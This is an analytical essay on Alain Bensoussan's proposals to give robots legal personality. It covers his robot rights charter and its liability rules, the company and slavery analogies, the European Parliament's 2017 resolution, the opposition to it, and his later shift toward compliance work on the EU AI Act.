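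By July 2013 he had opened a robot law department in his firm. He explained in Le Monde du Droit's *Alain Bensoussan : "Pour ne pas manquer ce nouveau tournant de l'histoire"* (2013) that the robot market was growing, that existing law was inadequate for it, and that law can slow a technology down or speed it up. He called robots "unidentified legal objects" because they fell somewhere between machines and AI. He compared the situation with computer law thirty years earlier, when computers had brought new disputes and Parliament had settled one of the largest with the software law of 1985. He expected robots to need their own law too.

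The 1985 law only adapted copyright to software, without creating a new kind of legal person. The history of software therefore supports adjusting existing law to robots at least as well as it supports making them legal persons.

In the monthly *Expertises*, Rozenfeld's (2021) introduction to *IA : pour un droit de rupture* credits Bensoussan's firm with the first robot law department. Le Monde du Droit and Bonnet both reported the launch in 2013 but did not call the department the first. The idea of robot personality was not Bensoussan's alone. His colleague Marie Soulez credits it to euRobotics, an EU-funded project that published proposals on robot law in 2012.

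According to the publisher's description of the 2025 book on the EU AI Act by Bensoussan, Bensoussan and Bensoussan-Brulé, Alain Bensoussan has studied AI since 1990. He may have, since AI at that time was mostly expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, and a computer lawyer could easily have come across them. But the claim remains unverified. The description cites no article or case from those years, and he did not mention AI when he listed his firm's main activities in 2007.

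He also founded the Association du droit des robots (ADDR), which calls for a legal framework for robotics. He explained why in *Interview d'Alain Bensoussan, Avocat spécialiste du droit numérique* (Auvray, 2017), where his main example was the driverless car, which makes decisions that its legal keeper has not made.

The firm used a robot to publicise the subject. On 23 July 2015 it took on Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran (Viart, 2016, *Nao Lexing, la « personnalité robot » au service du droit*). Bensoussan gave Nao the surname Lexing and a Facebook page, and joked that the robot had lied about its age to get the account. Nao then appeared at conferences as a mascot for robot personality.

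### The charter

Bensoussan put his idea into a charter of ten short articles, the *Charte des droits des robots*, and kept revising it. The 2014 draft (Bensoussan, 2014) is labelled "en devenir" (in the making). Version 5 followed in September 2015 (Bensoussan, 2015).

| | 2014 draft | Version 5, September 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a robot | An intelligent machine that can take decisions beyond automatic responses, moves autonomously and acts in concert with people | A machine with AI that takes autonomous decisions, can move autonomously and acts in concert with people |
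| Status | A legal person with rights and duties | An "artificial being" with a particular legal personality |
| Name and number | Both | Both |
| Capital | Yes, no amount given | Yes, no amount given |
| Legal representative | Yes, no further detail | Yes, either a human being or a company |
| Who is liable, in order | User; those who funded the capital; owner; designer of the intelligent systems | User; maker of the AI platform; makers of the robot's components; owner |

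Both definitions require a robot to be able to move, so a chatbot such as ChatGPT would not be a robot person. The only right the charter names for robots is a right to dignity, which covers just the personal data that the robot stores. Most of the articles impose duties on people. They must insure the robot, fit an emergency stop and keep a record of each operation for a month, so that someone can reconstruct an accident.

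If a restaurant's delivery robot breaks a shop window, the restaurant, as the user, is presumed liable under version 5. If the restaurant proves that it was not responsible, the shopkeeper turns to the maker of the AI platform, then to the makers of the components, and last to the owner. The compulsory insurance would probably pay. In court, the robot's legal representative would presumably speak for it, as a director does for a company, though the charter has no rules on procedure.

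Under the 2014 draft, the shopkeeper would have turned next to whoever had funded the robot's capital, and last to the designer of its AI. In 2015, Bensoussan dropped the funders and moved the AI's maker up to second. This makes sense, because the maker can do more than an investor to prevent accidents. But it leaves the capital without a clear purpose. The charter sets no minimum amount and doesn't specify who pays it in or when a victim can claim it.

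Nearly everything in this example would also work if the robot were ordinary property. Parliament could require the insurance and the records, and set the order of liability, without making the robot a person.

In 2021, Bensoussan proposed a larger role for robot personality. He told Rozenfeld that the robot itself should be liable without proof of fault, and that its own insurance should compensate the victim. The shopkeeper would not need to find out who had made the mistake. Bensoussan agreed with Rozenfeld's comparison to French traffic law, which protects pedestrians in a similar way. But traffic law protects them without treating cars as persons, so the comparison supports compulsory insurance more than it supports robot personality.

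### Companies as a precedent

His main argument for giving robots legal personality is historical. He told Viart that the law has not always treated every human being as a person. Under the Code Noir, which governed slavery in France's colonies, enslaved people did not have full legal personality. The law later gave companies their own personality. Bensoussan concluded that lawyers could create another kind for robots, with an identity, liability and dignity, without copying it from human beings. He told Auvray that nineteenth-century lawyers had created company personality so that investors could pool their money in a body separate from each of them.

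The company precedent is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a conscious being can be a legal person. Bensoussan's proposal doesn't require robots to be conscious, and one of Aimar's interviewees describes it as a legal fiction to protect victims. But the precedent doesn't show that robots need the status. A company has people who decide for it and usually earns money that its creditors can claim, whereas a robot has only the capital that someone else pays in.

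The comparison with slavery is much weaker. Enslaved people were human beings whom the law wronged, and Bensoussan's argument does not depend on robots being wronged in a similar way.

### Does existing law leave a gap?

Many lawyers thought that robots did not need a new status. A legal working group of France IA, a French government programme launched in January 2017, found that existing law and flexible contracts gave satisfactory legal security except in special cases. Soulez reported this finding and disagreed with it in a March 2018 article, *Legal questions about artificial intelligence*.

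She pointed out that French law makes people liable for things in their keeping, which it assumes they control, and makes employers liable for staff who take their orders. In her view, an autonomous system fits neither rule. Her example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages on Twitter within hours of its release in 2016. She asked whether the developer, the user, the owner or the chatbot was responsible.

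But Tay is not a very hard case, because Microsoft built it, released it and could switch it off. Contracts are a weaker part of the working group's answer, because a passer-by injured by a robot has no contract with anyone and has to rely on the general law of liability. Soulez is right that judges may have to stretch that law.

Bensoussan told Rozenfeld that two driverless cars from one manufacturer would behave differently if one had learned in London and the other in Mexico City. He therefore thought it arbitrary to hold the manufacturer liable for both, and acceptable only as a temporary rule. But the manufacturer chooses to sell a car that keeps learning, and it can test the car and limit what it learns. It is also much better placed than a pedestrian to bear the cost of an accident.

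### The European Parliament and the open letter

In February 2017 the European Parliament took up a similar idea in a resolution on civil law and robotics. It suggested that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Bensoussan was delighted and told Auvray that Parliament was ahead of both the member states and public demand. He also said that it had asked the European Commission for a directive that included the new status, but Parliament had asked the Commission only to consider the status.

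Aimar's interviewee credits Bensoussan with influencing Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member whose report led to the resolution. This is plausible, but she could also have found the idea in the euRobotics proposals, which had been public since 2012.

In April 2018, researchers and lawyers sent the Commission an open letter against legal personality for robots. Bensoussan quotes the letter in Planète Robots' *Réflexions sur la personne robot* (2018). Some signatories called the status "inappropriate and dangerous" and argued that a robot with a personality modelled on a human being's would hold human rights that conflicted with people's. Other critics feared that manufacturers would use the status to escape liability.

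He replied that the status would not make machines equal to humans or release manufacturers from their responsibilities. Citing Delvaux, he wrote that its purpose was to simplify the law so that victims could get compensation.

The reply largely rebuts the human rights objection, at least for his own version of robot personality. Dignity is the only human right in his charter, and it covers only stored personal data. He had also said in 2016 that robot personality should not derive from that of human beings.

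Bensoussan has a weaker answer to the fear that manufacturers would escape liability. Shareholders in a company normally lose only what they have put in. If a robot were liable in the same way and had little capital, someone with a serious injury might recover very little while the manufacturer paid nothing. The charter guards against this by keeping manufacturers among those who can be held liable and by requiring insurance. But in 2021 Bensoussan wanted the robot to be liable "like" a company and called the manufacturer's liability a temporary measure. He did not explain who would pay if the insurance ran out, which any law on robot personality would have to settle first.

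### The law in 2026

Neither France nor the EU has made robots legal persons. In French law they are property, with no rights or duties, as Lexing (2020) noted when announcing a broadcast with Bensoussan.

The EU has not created a separate liability regime for AI either. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). Instead, revised EU rules on defective products expressly count software and AI systems as products. Touati and colleagues add that these rules adapt the notion of a defect to systems that change over time, which partly answers Bensoussan's point about cars that learn. Outside these rules, national courts are dividing responsibility between designers and users case by case, as LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est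 responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?* reports.

The EU AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 to simplify its application, likewise leaves the duties with providers and deployers.

Bensoussan nevertheless sees traces of his idea in French law. An ordinance of 14 April 2021 makes the manufacturer responsible while a car drives itself. He told Rozenfeld that this implicitly recognised robot personality, since a driver can delegate only to something autonomous. The ordinance is better evidence against his idea, because the government accepted that the car was driving and still made the manufacturer responsible.

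### From robot law to compliance

Bensoussan published his first book on robot law, *Droit des robots*, in 2015 with his son Jérémy, also a lawyer at the firm. In an interview that September, he conceded that it was not clear what "robot law" referred to, partly because robots take so many forms (Bensoussan, 2015). He was betting that countries would end up with similar laws, as they had for software and personal data.

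The Lexing network tested this in 2016 with a comparative handbook on 17 countries. Bensoussan (2016) reported that most of the rules it found covered particular kinds of robot, mainly driverless cars and drones. Nevada, California, Michigan and the District of Columbia had laws on driverless cars, while France, Spain, Greece, Japan and Switzerland gave permits for trials. Countries were thus moving in a similar direction on cars, but not towards a general law of robots. Jost (2016) reported in *Intelligence artificielle : un avocat milite pour la notion de "personnalité robot"* that Bensoussan continued to campaign for a general law that year.

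*IA, robots et droit* (2019), also written with Jérémy, is much longer, at 631 pages. It covers consumer law, insurance, criminal law and weapons, among many other subjects, and compares 21 ethical charters and codes of conduct from Europe, Asia and the United States. Its summary still calls a new status for intelligent robots a pressing need and predicts that the law will have "no choice" but to follow the technology.

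His next article, *How to legally regulate artificial intelligence?* (Bensoussan, 2020), was more modest. It argued that soft law could guide companies and reassure the public until a proper legal framework arrived. Soft law means charters, guidelines, codes of conduct and similar texts that steer behaviour, mostly without binding force. He wanted a universal charter under which programmers would refuse to write code that threatens human rights. However, he was careless in the article about the difference between soft and binding law. The recommendations he calls non-binding include the GDPR, which is a binding regulation, and a ruling of the Constitutional Council.

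By 2021 the EU was preparing binding rules on AI. Bensoussan told Rozenfeld that the Commission's draft AI Act was right to start from risk and to cover all sectors, but that it was short-term law, comparable to the rules for putting medicines on the market. He would have begun with a charter of general principles and dealt with liability and dignity. He also proposed that when two AI systems agree, they should prevail over the human, who would make the final decision only in the rare cases where they disagree. This is risky because two systems trained on similar data can easily make the same mistake. The final Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

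That interview contains his latest clear argument for robot personality. He predicted that robots would have some equivalent of it within ten years, that is, by 2031.

Since then he has mostly explained how to use AI while complying with existing law. His book on algorithms and the law came out in 2023. His book on ChatGPT in legal work followed in 2024, according to the publisher's description of his book on the AI Act. He wrote the AI Act book with Jérémy Bensoussan and Virginie Bensoussan-Brulé for lawyers who have to apply the regulation to their clients' projects.

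The change is clearest in a talk he gave in December 2025 to ANDSI, an association of IT directors. Delort (2025), in *Alain Bensoussan : la DSI face à l'IA*, reports that he told them ordinary liability law applied to AI and blamed pressure from the big American technology companies for the loss of the proposed directive. One member asked whether giving ChatGPT a task was like delegating it to someone on the team. Bensoussan agreed that the person who delegates is responsible, though not necessarily guilty. He advised IT directors to write an AI charter, appoint a contact in each department, coordinate their work on the GDPR and the AI Act, and plan audits. The report does not mention robot personality, though he predicted that IT directors might one day manage intelligent humanoid robots. He thought strong AI could emerge as early as 2030 and superintelligence around 2040.

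According to Delort's summary of that talk, Bensoussan said that the AI Act does not define AI and that it classes ChatGPT as high-risk. Both points need correction. The Act defines an "AI system". It also has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use.

In spring 2026 he wrote a *Planète Robots* column on copyright and AI-generated works, according to Lexing's May newsletter (Lexing, 2026). Soulez had suggested in 2018 that robot personality might help here, because French law accepts only a human being as an author. The newsletter describes the column as a search for a new balance and does not mention robot personality as a solution.

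In its June newsletter, Lexing (2026) announced his video on AI charters, which it expects every company to need. Unlike his 2014 charter, these govern how a company and its staff use AI. He also discussed robots on building sites with the construction magazine *Le Moniteur*. On 19 June he took part in a seminar on AI and justice at the Pau court of appeal (Lexing 2026, July issue). Three weeks later he was due in Marseille for a round table on whether AI would transform accountancy (Lexing 2026, August issue).
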